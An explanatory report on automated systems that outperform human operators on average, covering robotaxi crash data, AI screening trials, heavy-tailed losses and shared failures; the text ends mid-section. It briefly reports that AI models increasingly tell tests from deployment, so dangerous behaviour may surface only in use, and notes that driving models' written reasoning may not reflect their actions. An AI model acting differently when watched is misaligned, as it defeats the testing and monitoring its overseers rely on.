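# Automated systems that beat human operators on average, and the risk of rare catastrophic failure

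## What is the argument for replacing human operators with better-performing machines?

An operator is the person or machine that makes the decisions in a running process, such as driving, trading or giving treatment. For most of the history of automation, the operator was a person and the machine helped. Machines now do some of this work alone, and on many average measures they do it better than people. Supporters take this as a reason to put machines in charge, while critics worry that a machine that does better on average may still have a rare failure so harmful that it outweighs the gains. ACM Ubiquity's *Can Robots Be Trusted?* (2015) had already raised both points. It gave reasons to expect better decisions from machines on average, but warned that they would be better only "most of the time". It described a hospital system that had cut medication errors overall but still let a teenage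 patient receive a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic.

Suppose a transport authority must decide whether a driverless taxi fleet should replace the human drivers in its city. The driverless cars have fewer crashes per mile. Is that enough to justify replacing the drivers?

Nevada made a similar choice in August 2026, when its transport commissioners voted unanimously to let three companies carry paying passengers in driverless cars in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. Tesla may run up to 5,000 vehicles in the first year, and Waymo and Aviari up to 1,000 each. According to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026), the companies must insure the vehicles, document their inspection, report crashes, give first responders a 24-hour contact and ask permission before changing where or how the cars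 operate. None of the listed conditions concerns how the software decides what to do. A person will not always be able to step in, either. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reported that federal regulators are clearing the way for taxis with no steering wheel.

### Four premises and a conclusion

The case for saying yes often arrives as a single number. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers have, in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), and Waymo itself publishes a 95% reduction in crashes that cause serious injury or worse. To get from a number like that to a decision, the authority needs an argument. Written out in full, it runs:

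1. The machine fails less often than the human operators it would replace.
2. Its failures, taken one by one, are no worse than theirs.
3. Its record comes from the conditions in which it will work.
4. Its failures do not strike together.

Therefore the machine does less total harm.

Anyone who accepts all four premises has good reason to accept the conclusion, at least for a fixed amount of work. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) objects that if driverless taxis are pleasant enough that people travel more, total harm could rise even while each mile gets safer. An average failure rate also directly supports only the claim that the machine fails less often. The claims about severity, conditions and failing together need separate evidence, which a company may lack even if it publishes an excellent crash rate.

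Four terms help to keep these claims apart:

- failure rate: failures per unit of work, such as per mile, per hour or per decision;
- severity: the harm that a single failure does;
- expected harm: the sum, over all possible failures, of probability times severity;
- tail: the small share of outcomes in which losses are largest.

A driverless fleet can crash less often than human drivers and still have a higher expected harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose human drivers have ten crashes per million miles and each does $20,000 of harm, for an expected harm of $200,000. Over the same distance, the fleet has three crashes of the same size, which do $60,000 of harm. It also has a one-in-a-thousand chance per million miles of a failure that does $200 million of harm, which adds $200,000 to its expected harm. The fleet therefore crashes about 70% less often, but its expected harm is $260,000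 per million miles, 30% more than the human figure. More than three-quarters of that total comes from the rare failure, which most records of a few million miles would not contain.

The example favours the machine if the chance of the very bad failure is instead one in ten thousand. The fleet's expected harm then drops to $80,000, and replacing the drivers looks like an easy decision. The choice depends on the probability of that failure, which the crash rate does not measure. Statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when the largest events dominate the total in this way.

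Safety engineers already define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that ISO 26262, the international standard on the functional safety of road vehicles, uses this definition. ISO 26262 counts injury to people as harm, while UL 4600, a standard specific to autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property and the environment. What counts as harm affects which incidents a safety measure includes. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these cases injured someone. Often a robotaxi had stopped in the way of a fire engine without crashing, so a crash rate would not include the incident.

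### Where the average gives no help

A count of failures treats them all alike, whatever their severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI programs that carry out tasks on their own: a mean success rate does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files. The same problem arises with cars. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, struck the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then lost track of the person, and the car pulled over to the side of the road with the pedestrian trapped underneath. A crash count records this as one crash. Koopman and Widen grant that human drivers also make such mistakes, so the case does not prove that machines fail worse, but it does show that severity needs to be measured separately.

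Differences in driving conditions make the comparison harder. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that comparing Waymo's record with human driving in general was "not apples to apples", because its cars had so far driven mostly on urban streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Driverless systems also have parts that a human driver doesn't need. The *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) gives this as one reason their risks are hard to compare with those of existing systems. Koopman and Widen describe a group of robotaxis that, unlike cars with human drivers, needed a phone signal to move and stalled after a concert on another street overloaded the mobile phone network.

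Dangerous behaviour in general-purpose AI could also go undetected until the system is in use, because it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*).

Automated cars can also fail together. Human drivers mostly crash one at a time, for unrelated reasons, but a thousand cars that run the same software have the same flaws, so one flaw can cause a shared failure that affects many of them at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped where they were and jammed major intersections. Clustered failures raise expected harm only when losses compound, as they can when hundreds of stalled taxis keep an ambulance from getting through. Otherwise, ten failures on one day do as much harm as ten spread over a year. Clustering also makes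 a clean record less informative, because a fleet may drive for years before it meets the event that stops all of it.

Running the same software in every car also has an advantage, because one update can correct a mistake in all of them. After Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses, the company issued a recall to update the software. Jonathan Slotkin, a trauma doctor who argues for faster adoption, said in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025) that such a mistake "can be rapidly remedied with a software update". No one can correct every human driver in a city overnight. But an update can also make every car worse overnight, so the safety engineer Philip Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" on their safety data after each major one. Waymo responds that every major update first goes through rigorous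 testing and a readiness review.

### Judging by results and looking inside

An authority can look for the missing evidence through outcome testing or inspection of reasoning. Outcome testing measures a system's results, in trials or in use, without examining how it reached them. Examples include crash rates, simulator runs and clinical trials. Inspection of reasoning examines how the system reaches its decisions, and what an authority can inspect depends on how engineers built the system.

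The reasoning of a hand-written program is in its instructions, so a reviewer can read them line by line and work out which rule produces which action. Koopman and Widen mention a driving system whose makers programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, which violated traffic law and led to a safety recall. Anyone who read that instruction could have objected before any car ran a stop sign. Reading the code helps less when the fault is a missing rule.

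Instead of following such rules, a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs by arithmetic on a very large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusted until the outputs fitted the examples. No person wrote the reasoning that this arithmetic carries out. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a shift towards such networks in driving. Older modular designs separate perception, prediction and planning, and engineers define by hand what passes between the stages. Newer end-to-end networks compute the car's motion directly from sensor data. An inspector could read every number in such a network and still not know why the car braked.

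The newer design may also fail in less expected places. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that end-to-end autopilots had many more safety failures than modular ones in situations that were not among the most critical. Testers with a limited budget, who sensibly concentrate on the hardest cases, would tend to miss these failures.

The remaining kind of system is a language model that also writes out a chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer or action. Alpamayo-R1, for example, uses camera images and the car's recent motion to write a short reason for what the car should do, such as moving left because a stopped truck blocks the right side. It then plans roughly the next six seconds of driving. An inspector can read the reason in plain language, but it may not match what the underlying neural network computed.

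In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) separate reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that reflects how the system chose its action, a quality called faithfulness. In their example, a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the system's text gives the tree as the reason for changing lanes. If that reasoning is faithful, the car should drive straight on when someone edits the tree out of the picture. Current models' reasoning may not be faithful. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) found that changing the meaning of the written reasons in four driving models moved the planned path only a little.

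A system's reasoning is unexamined when nobody has checked how it reaches its right answers, even if a fleet using it has driven a hundred million miles without trouble. Koopman and Widen recount how a robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has a pivot in the middle. The robotaxi's software had detected both halves of the bus but tracked the front and ignored the rear. Presumably that method works well enough behind most buses, and every uneventful trip would have counted as a success.

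### Three positions on handing over control

One position is that a machine should be allowed to operate if it performs better than humans on average. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), safety engineers call this condition a positive risk balance, and for driverless cars they typically mean a lower death rate than that of comparable human-driven cars. The argument is that delay causes avoidable deaths. More than 100 people die on US roads every day, and Slotkin compares holding back driverless cars to keeping patients on a placebo after a trial has shown that the treatment works. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a 2025 post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, pairs this with an opposing comparison, that regulators would halt a drug trial with so many deaths. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the test in a trial is whether treated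 patients do worse than untreated ones.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compared two futures for the United States. If cars 10% safer than the average human driver had gone on sale in 2020 and improved to about 90% safer by 2035, they would have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. Waiting until 2040 for nearly perfect cars would have saved 580,000. Earlier introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios that the researchers ran. However, the result depends on the cars being safer than human drivers when introduced, and the researchers acknowledged that there was no accepted method for telling when a car had reached that point. People who favor early introduction see no special need to understand how the machine works internally, just as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

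A more cautious authority would withhold control from a machine until there was good evidence that its chance of a very severe failure was below a stated limit. Aviation uses such limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate, hard constraint, because a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still average well. Koopman and Widen likewise reject "better than a human driver" as a sufficient test, in part because total harm can fall while risk shifts from some people to others. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) makes the more general point that showing a system is "safe enough" takes an argument as well as a number.

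If the machine really is safer, people die whom it would have saved while the authority waits for proof, and that proof may take a long time. Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

The remaining position is that a machine should get control only if people can inspect its reasoning. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) objected to collecting more miles as proof of safety and to the opacity of systems that engineers develop from data, arguing that "if an autonomous vehicle kills someone, we need to know the reason". The hope is that inspection will reveal a fault in the reasoning before a rare situation exposes it. If the car writes out its reasoning, a monitor (a person or program that reads the reasoning or actions and raises an alarm) might also be able to check it while the car drives, as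 *Alpamayo-R1* suggests.

An authority that relies on inspection might reject a safer machine because nobody can explain it, or approve a worse one because its explanations are convincing. Finding no fault is also weak evidence unless the inspector would have found a fault if there were one. An authority could instead combine approaches, either by accepting inspection as part of the evidence that the risk of catastrophic failure is below some limit, or by letting a small fleet operate on the basis of its average record while inspectors examine the software.

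## How strong is the evidence that machines beat human operators on average?

The first of the four premises, that the machine fails less often than the people it would replace, has the most data behind it. The best of that data covers driving, and nearly all the miles in it come from one company. Supporters want officials to base their decisions on this data. Smart Cities Dive quoted Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, as saying that people should judge driverless cars by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not by "a single viral video".

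### Waymo's own comparison

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about a third of them in Phoenix and most of the rest in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Its cars had about 3, or 95% fewer. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, although Waymo has no statistically significant result for deaths alone.

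Its cars also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, about 183 compared with the 1,024 expected at the human rate. The reduction was largest at intersections, with 15 injury crashes against an expected 404, and smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. These counts include crashes that someone else caused.

The number of Waymo crashes comes from reports that federal regulators require. To estimate the expected human number, Waymo's researchers divide the crashes in police records for the counties where its cars operate by the miles people drive there. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars have driven little. They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers adds two cars to the human total, while a collision between a human driver and a Waymo car adds only one to Waymo's.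 Across the United States there are 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is.

Waymo then adjusts the human crash rate for location. Dense parts of a city have more crashes per mile, so the researchers weight each area by how much Waymo drives there. They also correct the injury crash rate for under-reporting. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the police figure has to go up by nearly half.

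After both adjustments, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars have 0.67, which is 82% lower. The under-reporting correction is the easiest part to dispute, because it is a national estimate and cities differ. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo's rate of crashes in which an airbag goes off is also 82% lower than the human rate, and that comparison doesn't use the correction.

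Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo still cannot adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow. Its crash record pools every software version since the service began, so it is only indirect evidence about the current one. The cars can also request help from remote staff in ambiguous situations, so the record reflects how they perform with human help available.

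### A second count by outside researchers

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provides an outside check on Waymo's research on its own vehicles. It compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas.

The researchers faced the same mismatch in reporting, but they cut the machine figure down instead of scaling the human figure up. Until 2025, federal rules made driverless companies report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, while human drivers often don't report far worse crashes. The researchers removed duplicates from 1,692 federal records, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, involved a human at the wheel or were not really crashes, and two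 that lacked a usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo car without a human driver.

Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. This is the 68% reduction in the institute's headline, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate in Phoenix (by 76%), Los Angeles (71%) and San Francisco (35%), but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been about half the human rate.

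The result depends heavily on how the researchers read those descriptions. The human figure leaves out minor scrapes, so a fair comparison must also leave them out of the 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars in the sample. Counting all 372 would give a rate above 7 per million miles, well over the human figure. But the descriptions come from the companies and are incomplete. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort the federal reports by a similar rule. Of the 512 incidents whose reports named a police agency in a separate field, the model labelled 237 as too minor to report because the written description never mentioned the police.

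A human reader of the same descriptions could make the same mistake, which would bias the comparison in the machine's favour. But the mistake would have to be very large to change the conclusion. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes over those miles, more than three times the number the researchers counted.

The study also relied on Waymo for the mileage, because no national rule makes companies publish it. The human benchmark varies too. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while outside researchers, Teoh and colleagues, estimate 1.27. Their figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and is not corrected for under-reporting. Waymo's figure includes that correction and gives most weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Waymo's cars have a lower crash rate than either benchmark,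 by 90% on one and 76% on the other. An authority can rely on the direction of the result much more than on the exact percentage.

### Empty cars and other companies

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from cars having nobody inside to hurt, rather than from better driving. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but about half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes were empty. Across several companies, Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of crashes involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human-driven cars. For driverless cars with a person on board, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the apparent gap in severity, though cars with passengers may also travel on different routes and at different speeds from empty ones.

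Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that its airbag crashes have fallen about as much as its injury crashes. This is good evidence that the cars avoid collisions, but weaker evidence that the collisions they still have are milder. Jang's data also give some support for milder collisions, since even the driverless cars with people on board had a lower share of injuries than human-driven ones.

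The results do not carry over to driverless cars in general. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. An early study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), compared driverless cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco. It found fewer crashes per million miles for Waymo but more for Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023. The samples were too small to establish whether either company's cars were safer than human drivers, but the different results show why a regulator should not treat driverless cars as a single product. Nevada approved three companies in one vote, and only Waymo has a crash rate in any of these studies.

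Jang compared the kinds of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, which made it possible to include every company without knowing its mileage. A smaller share of driverless crashes involve a single vehicle or a turn across another car's path. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, while human drivers hit and were hit equally often. This method can show how the mix of crashes differs, but a company whose cars crashed twice as often in the same proportions would get the same result.

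### Medicine and expert judgement

Hospitals can randomly assign people to the machine or to the usual service, which is hard to arrange on the roads. Random assignment makes the groups alike from the start, so researchers don't have to construct a benchmark.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each breast scan, which is standard practice. In the other, an AI program decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, and helped them spot possible cancers. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

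The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after one screening has missed them and before the next is due. There were 1.55 per thousand women screened with AI and 1.76 per thousand screened without it. That is 12% fewer, but the range of uncertainty runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result met the trial's goal of showing that screening with AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure, but it did not show that screening with AI was better.

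The trial tested AI only alongside radiologists. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the AI never made the final decision. The result is a good reason to give radiologists the AI, but it is much weaker evidence for removing them, because nobody measured how many of the AI's mistakes they caught.

The case that machines judge better than experts is much older than modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

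Grove, Zald and colleagues extended the comparison to 136 studies of health and behaviour in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula won clearly in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties. Grove and Meehl's earlier count of the same studies, published in 1996, gave 64 wins for the formulas, 64 ties and 8 losses. Experience did not remove the formulas' advantage, and the experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person they were assessing. A common explanation is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a person weighs them differently from one day to the next.

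Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, but anyone who hears the news knows to ignore the prediction. Meehl thought that experts claim to see such exceptions far too often, and the later studies support him on average. But those studies mostly measured accuracy over many ordinary cases. A formula could beat experts on nearly all of those cases and still do badly in the rare case where the missing fact matters most.

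### Which human should the machine beat?

All these comparisons need a human baseline, and for driving the choice of baseline is disputed. Waymo and the insurance institute both use all drivers on the road, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Eric Teoh, the institute study's lead author, lists the absence of such lapses as one of the machine's advantages. But according to his study, a lower crash rate than humans have does not by itself make a driverless fleet "safe".

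Waymo argues that the broad benchmark is the right one for measuring how its cars change the current level of harm. A transport authority faces the same question, and the benchmark answers it if the rides replace a typical mix of human driving. The comparison understates the cars' benefit if they mostly replace drunk drivers, and overstates it if they mostly replace sober taxi drivers. Waymo says that no public data would allow a full comparison with taxi drivers.

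The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter standard than beating the average driver. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. A machine slightly better than the average driver could make the roads safer overall and still be less safe than a careful and competent driver.

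Nobody can calculate the crash rate of careful drivers directly, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. A careful driver would need less than a third of the average crash rate to match Waymo in the institute's study, and less than a fifth to match it on Waymo's own injury figures. Some people may manage that, but it is difficult because these rates include being hit by others, which even a careful driver can only partly avoid.

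Safety depends on the vehicle as well as the driver. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman objects to comparing new robotaxis full of safety features with a human fleet that includes cars more than 20 years old. Waymo cites a study covering 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. In that study, newer cars seem to explain very little of the gap.

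Koopman's more basic objection is that careful driving involves more than a low crash rate. Before one of the company's recalls, Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses. A competent driver does not do this, even if no child is crossing. Koopman would make "no worse than human drivers on average" one condition among several, including obedience to traffic rules, and exceeding one condition would not make up for failing another. The crash statistics are strong evidence on the first condition, but a regulator who accepts Koopman's view would still need evidence on the rest.

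Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before crashes went up, but the real threshold depends on what the rides replace, which is not always a trip in a human-driven car. If Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes holds, people who would otherwise have driven could travel more than five times as far before their injury crashes rose. For someone who would have taken the train, which is safer per passenger-mile than a car, switching to a robotaxi adds risk on a trip of any length.

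### The cost of waiting

If an automated system is safer than human operators, delaying its introduction also harms people. According to Waymo's figures, every million miles that a city leaves to human drivers results in roughly three extra injury crashes. RAND's comparison of early and late introduction is the best-known attempt to estimate the total harm from delay.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates deaths in each year with and without automated cars. The user chooses the inputs, and the model does not predict any of them. The user sets how fast total driving grows, how the safety of ordinary cars changes, how quickly automated cars spread and how much extra travel they cause. The user also sets how safe the automated cars are at first and later on, and whether cars already on the road can receive improvements.

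Introducing automated cars earlier saves more lives mainly because adoption is slow. In the early scenario, the cars need 40 years to reach 80% of all miles, so a 20-year head start makes a large difference. The cars also improve faster when they drive more. In the near term, however, RAND found that earlier introduction saved more lives in most scenarios but not all.

The model represents safety as a rate per mile that changes over time. None of its inputs represents a failure shared by many cars or a new kind of disaster. A year earlier, Kalra's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (RAND, 2016) had suggested allowing cars that are safer than the average driver "while still ensuring they don't create new risks". The model assumes that this condition is met.

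There are reasons to doubt that machines beat human operators on average. Supporters often point out that human error causes more than 90% of crashes, but IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that automation moves human error from driving into the software, where it can go unnoticed. A per-mile rate also would not predict a failure like the one in San Francisco, where a power cut stopped many Waymo cars at once.

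The omission matters only if the number of deaths left out is large compared with the 520,000 lives that separate the two RAND scenarios. A software fault that killed 10,000 people in one day would be an appalling disaster, but it would cancel less than 2% of that difference. Over fifty years, the case for starting early survives almost any plausible single car disaster.

The benefit is much more fragile in the first years. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If cars 10% safer than average had driven a tenth of that year's miles, they would have prevented roughly 370 deaths, and one faulty update that killed 400 people would have cancelled that gain. The long-run benefit depends on deployment continuing after such an event, which may be difficult. According to Teoh and colleagues, two crashes, one involving an Uber test car and the other a Cruise robotaxi, were enough to damage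 public confidence and shut down driverless programmes.

Kalra told RAND that a backlash could halt the industry and lead to "potentially the greatest loss of life over time", and that the best time to start is probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Her spouse was president of a company developing autonomous vehicles at the time, though RAND says this did not influence the work. Waymo's reported margin over human drivers is already far beyond the 10% in RAND's early scenario, so the case for allowing its cars on the road is stronger than for the cars RAND imagined.

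The calculation leaves considerable room for error because road deaths are so common and a single crash kills few people compared with the yearly total. There would be much less room if an operator's worst failure could do more harm than decades of ordinary mistakes.

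## When does a lower failure rate still mean more harm?

An invented example shows what happens when one failure can be very large.

### A thousand operators and one machine

Suppose 1,000 people each make 1,000 decisions a year. They err once in 1,000 decisions, and each error does 1 unit of harm, so their errors do 1,000 units of harm a year. A machine that takes over all million decisions errs once in 10,000, so its ordinary errors do only 100 units of harm a year. But every copy of the machine runs the same software, and each year there is a 1% chance of a shared failure that does 100,000 units of harm. That risk adds an expected 1,000 units a year, which brings the machine's expected harm to 1,100 units, 10% more than the human figure.

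With a 1% chance of disaster each year, the machine has about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of running for ten years without one. Over a decade without a disaster, its total harm would be about 1,000, compared with 10,000 for the people it replaced.

The machine reduces the harm from ordinary errors by 900 a year, so the two options are equally harmful when the disaster adds an average of 900 a year. This happens if the yearly chance of disaster is 0.9%. The machine's expected annual harm is 600 if the chance is 0.5% and 2,100 if it is 2%. The decision depends on this chance, but a decade without a disaster is weak evidence of what it is, because the probability of such a decade is 0.95 at a yearly chance of 0.5% and 0.82 at 2%.

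If each of the thousand copies made the same wrong decision once, the harm would be 1,000, the same as in an ordinary year of human error. For a shared failure to cause harm of 100,000, either the losses have to compound or each copy has to make 100 wrong decisions before anyone stops it. At 1,000 decisions a year, a copy makes 100 decisions in a little over five weeks.

The size of the disaster depends partly on how fast someone notices. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) write expected loss as the product of the chance that the system fails, the chance that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the average severity of that harm. They argue that organisations spend too much on reducing failures and too little on stopping them from doing harm, which depends on how quickly people detect a fault and whether they can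 halt the system. In the example, stopping every copy after one week would cut the harm from the disaster to about 19,000 and the machine's expected harm to about 290. The machine would then be by far the better choice, even though it would fail just as often. Srivastava and Sah assume that the level of automation doesn't affect how often the system fails, but acknowledge that this may not hold, for instance if companies test their most automated systems more thoroughly.

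### Heavy tails

The example has disasters of only one size, but real losses vary in size, and their total depends on how quickly the large ones become rare. In a common model, the Pareto distribution, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail index. At α = 3, losses ten times as large are a thousand times as rare.

At α = 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, so losses between 10 and 100 add as much to the mean as losses between 1 and 10. Losses between 100 and 1,000 add the same amount again, and so on without end. The mean is therefore infinite, as it is for any α below 1.

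When α is above 1, the mean is αm/(α − 1). Losses above x make up a share (m/x)^(α−1) of the total harm, and the worst fraction q of events are those above m/q^(1/α). Putting the two together, the worst fraction q accounts for a share q^((α−1)/α) of all harm. With the smallest loss set to 1, the worst 1% of events compare as follows:

| Tail index α | Median loss | Mean loss | Share of all harm from the worst 1% | Average loss within the worst 1% |
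|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 5% | 7 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 22% | 65 |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 66% | 724 |

The median loss is almost the same at α = 3 and α = 1.1, so someone who saw only everyday failures would struggle to tell which kind of system they had.

A sample average then usually comes out too low. With α = 1.1, for example, the true mean is 11. The largest 0.01% of losses account for 43% of all harm, but 99% of records of 100 losses contain none of them, and those records average about 6. The other 1% average nearly 500, which brings the average across all records up to 11. An authority has only one record, so its estimate will probably be too low.

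Nuclear power is an example. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimates the cost of each of 174 accidents at nuclear facilities between 1946 and 2014, including cleanup, evacuation, lost output and $6 million for each death. Accidents costing more than $20 million became less frequent per reactor from the 1970s onwards. After Chernobyl in 1986, the rate settled at roughly two to three a year for every thousand reactors. The median cost of these accidents also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards.

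Meanwhile, the tail of the loss distribution became heavier. Losses after 1980 fit a Pareto distribution with α of about 0.55, and one accident, Fukushima in 2011, accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 accidents. A regulator who followed only the accident rate and the median cost would have concluded that the industry was getting safer.

Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better control of a complex system can suppress small accidents but make extreme ones larger. They also think it plausible that the industry began to report more of its small accidents, which would lower the median without making any reactor safer. The evidence on the tail is thin because it rests on 59 accidents since 1980 and a handful of very large ones. When the index α is below 1, the largest event typically accounts for about 1 − α of the total. An index of 0.55 would therefore suggest a share of 45% for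 Fukushima, while its actual share of 60% corresponds to an index of 0.4, as *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) points out.

At either value, the formula gives an infinite average cost. The true average is finite because an accident can destroy only what exists, but it depends on the largest possible loss, which nobody knows. Wheatley and colleagues estimate the expected cost at about $1.5 billion a year worldwide if Fukushima is the worst that can happen, and about $5.5 billion if the worst case is ten times as large.

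Engineers usually estimate this risk by listing the ways a plant could fail and giving each a probability and a cost. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found that this method assigns almost no probability to losses far beyond $1 billion, while losses from past accidents follow a tail with an index of about 0.7 and no visible upper limit. Specialists in the method reply that many of these analyses cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant. That may be a fair defence of the engineers, but it means their totals leave out part of the risk.

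None of this proves that nuclear power does more harm than the alternatives. Wheatley and colleagues note that cost-benefit calculations for coal leave out deaths from air pollution. Such steady harm can add up to more than the harm from rare disasters.

### What the mean hides

Expected shortfall, also called conditional value-at-risk, is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Ahn and Kim (2025) use it in *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation* as one way to compare options such as competing self-driving programs.

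In the thousand-operator example, the mean annual harm is similar for humans and the machine, at 1,000 and 1,100. If people err independently, the expected shortfall for humans (the average harm in the worst 5% of years) is about 1,065. For the machine it is about 20,100, nearly 19 times as high, because one in five of its worst years contains the disaster. A regulator who compared only the means would miss this difference.

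A simple cut-off can be even more misleading than the mean. Suppose the regulator compares the level of harm that each option exceeds only one year in twenty. That level is about 1,050 for the people and less than 120 for the machine. The machine's figure is low because its disaster comes only one year in a hundred, which puts it beyond the cut-off. Expected shortfall includes the disaster because it averages the harm in all the years beyond the cut-off.

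Estimating expected shortfall requires data from the worst cases, which are rare. Ahn and Kim show that the standard estimates become unreliable for the most extreme losses. They propose estimating how heavy each option's tail is and choosing the option with the lightest. They prove that, for sufficiently extreme losses, this gives the same choice as expected shortfall and three other common measures. The method extrapolates from fairly large losses to enormous ones, so it works only if both follow the same pattern. It would fail in the thousand-operator example, where every ordinary error causes a loss of exactly 1, so those errors provide no information about the loss of 100,000.

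### Copies that fail together

The machine's bad years are severe because its copies fail together. Suppose n operators each have losses with variance σ² (a measure of spread), and the losses of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their total loss is nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

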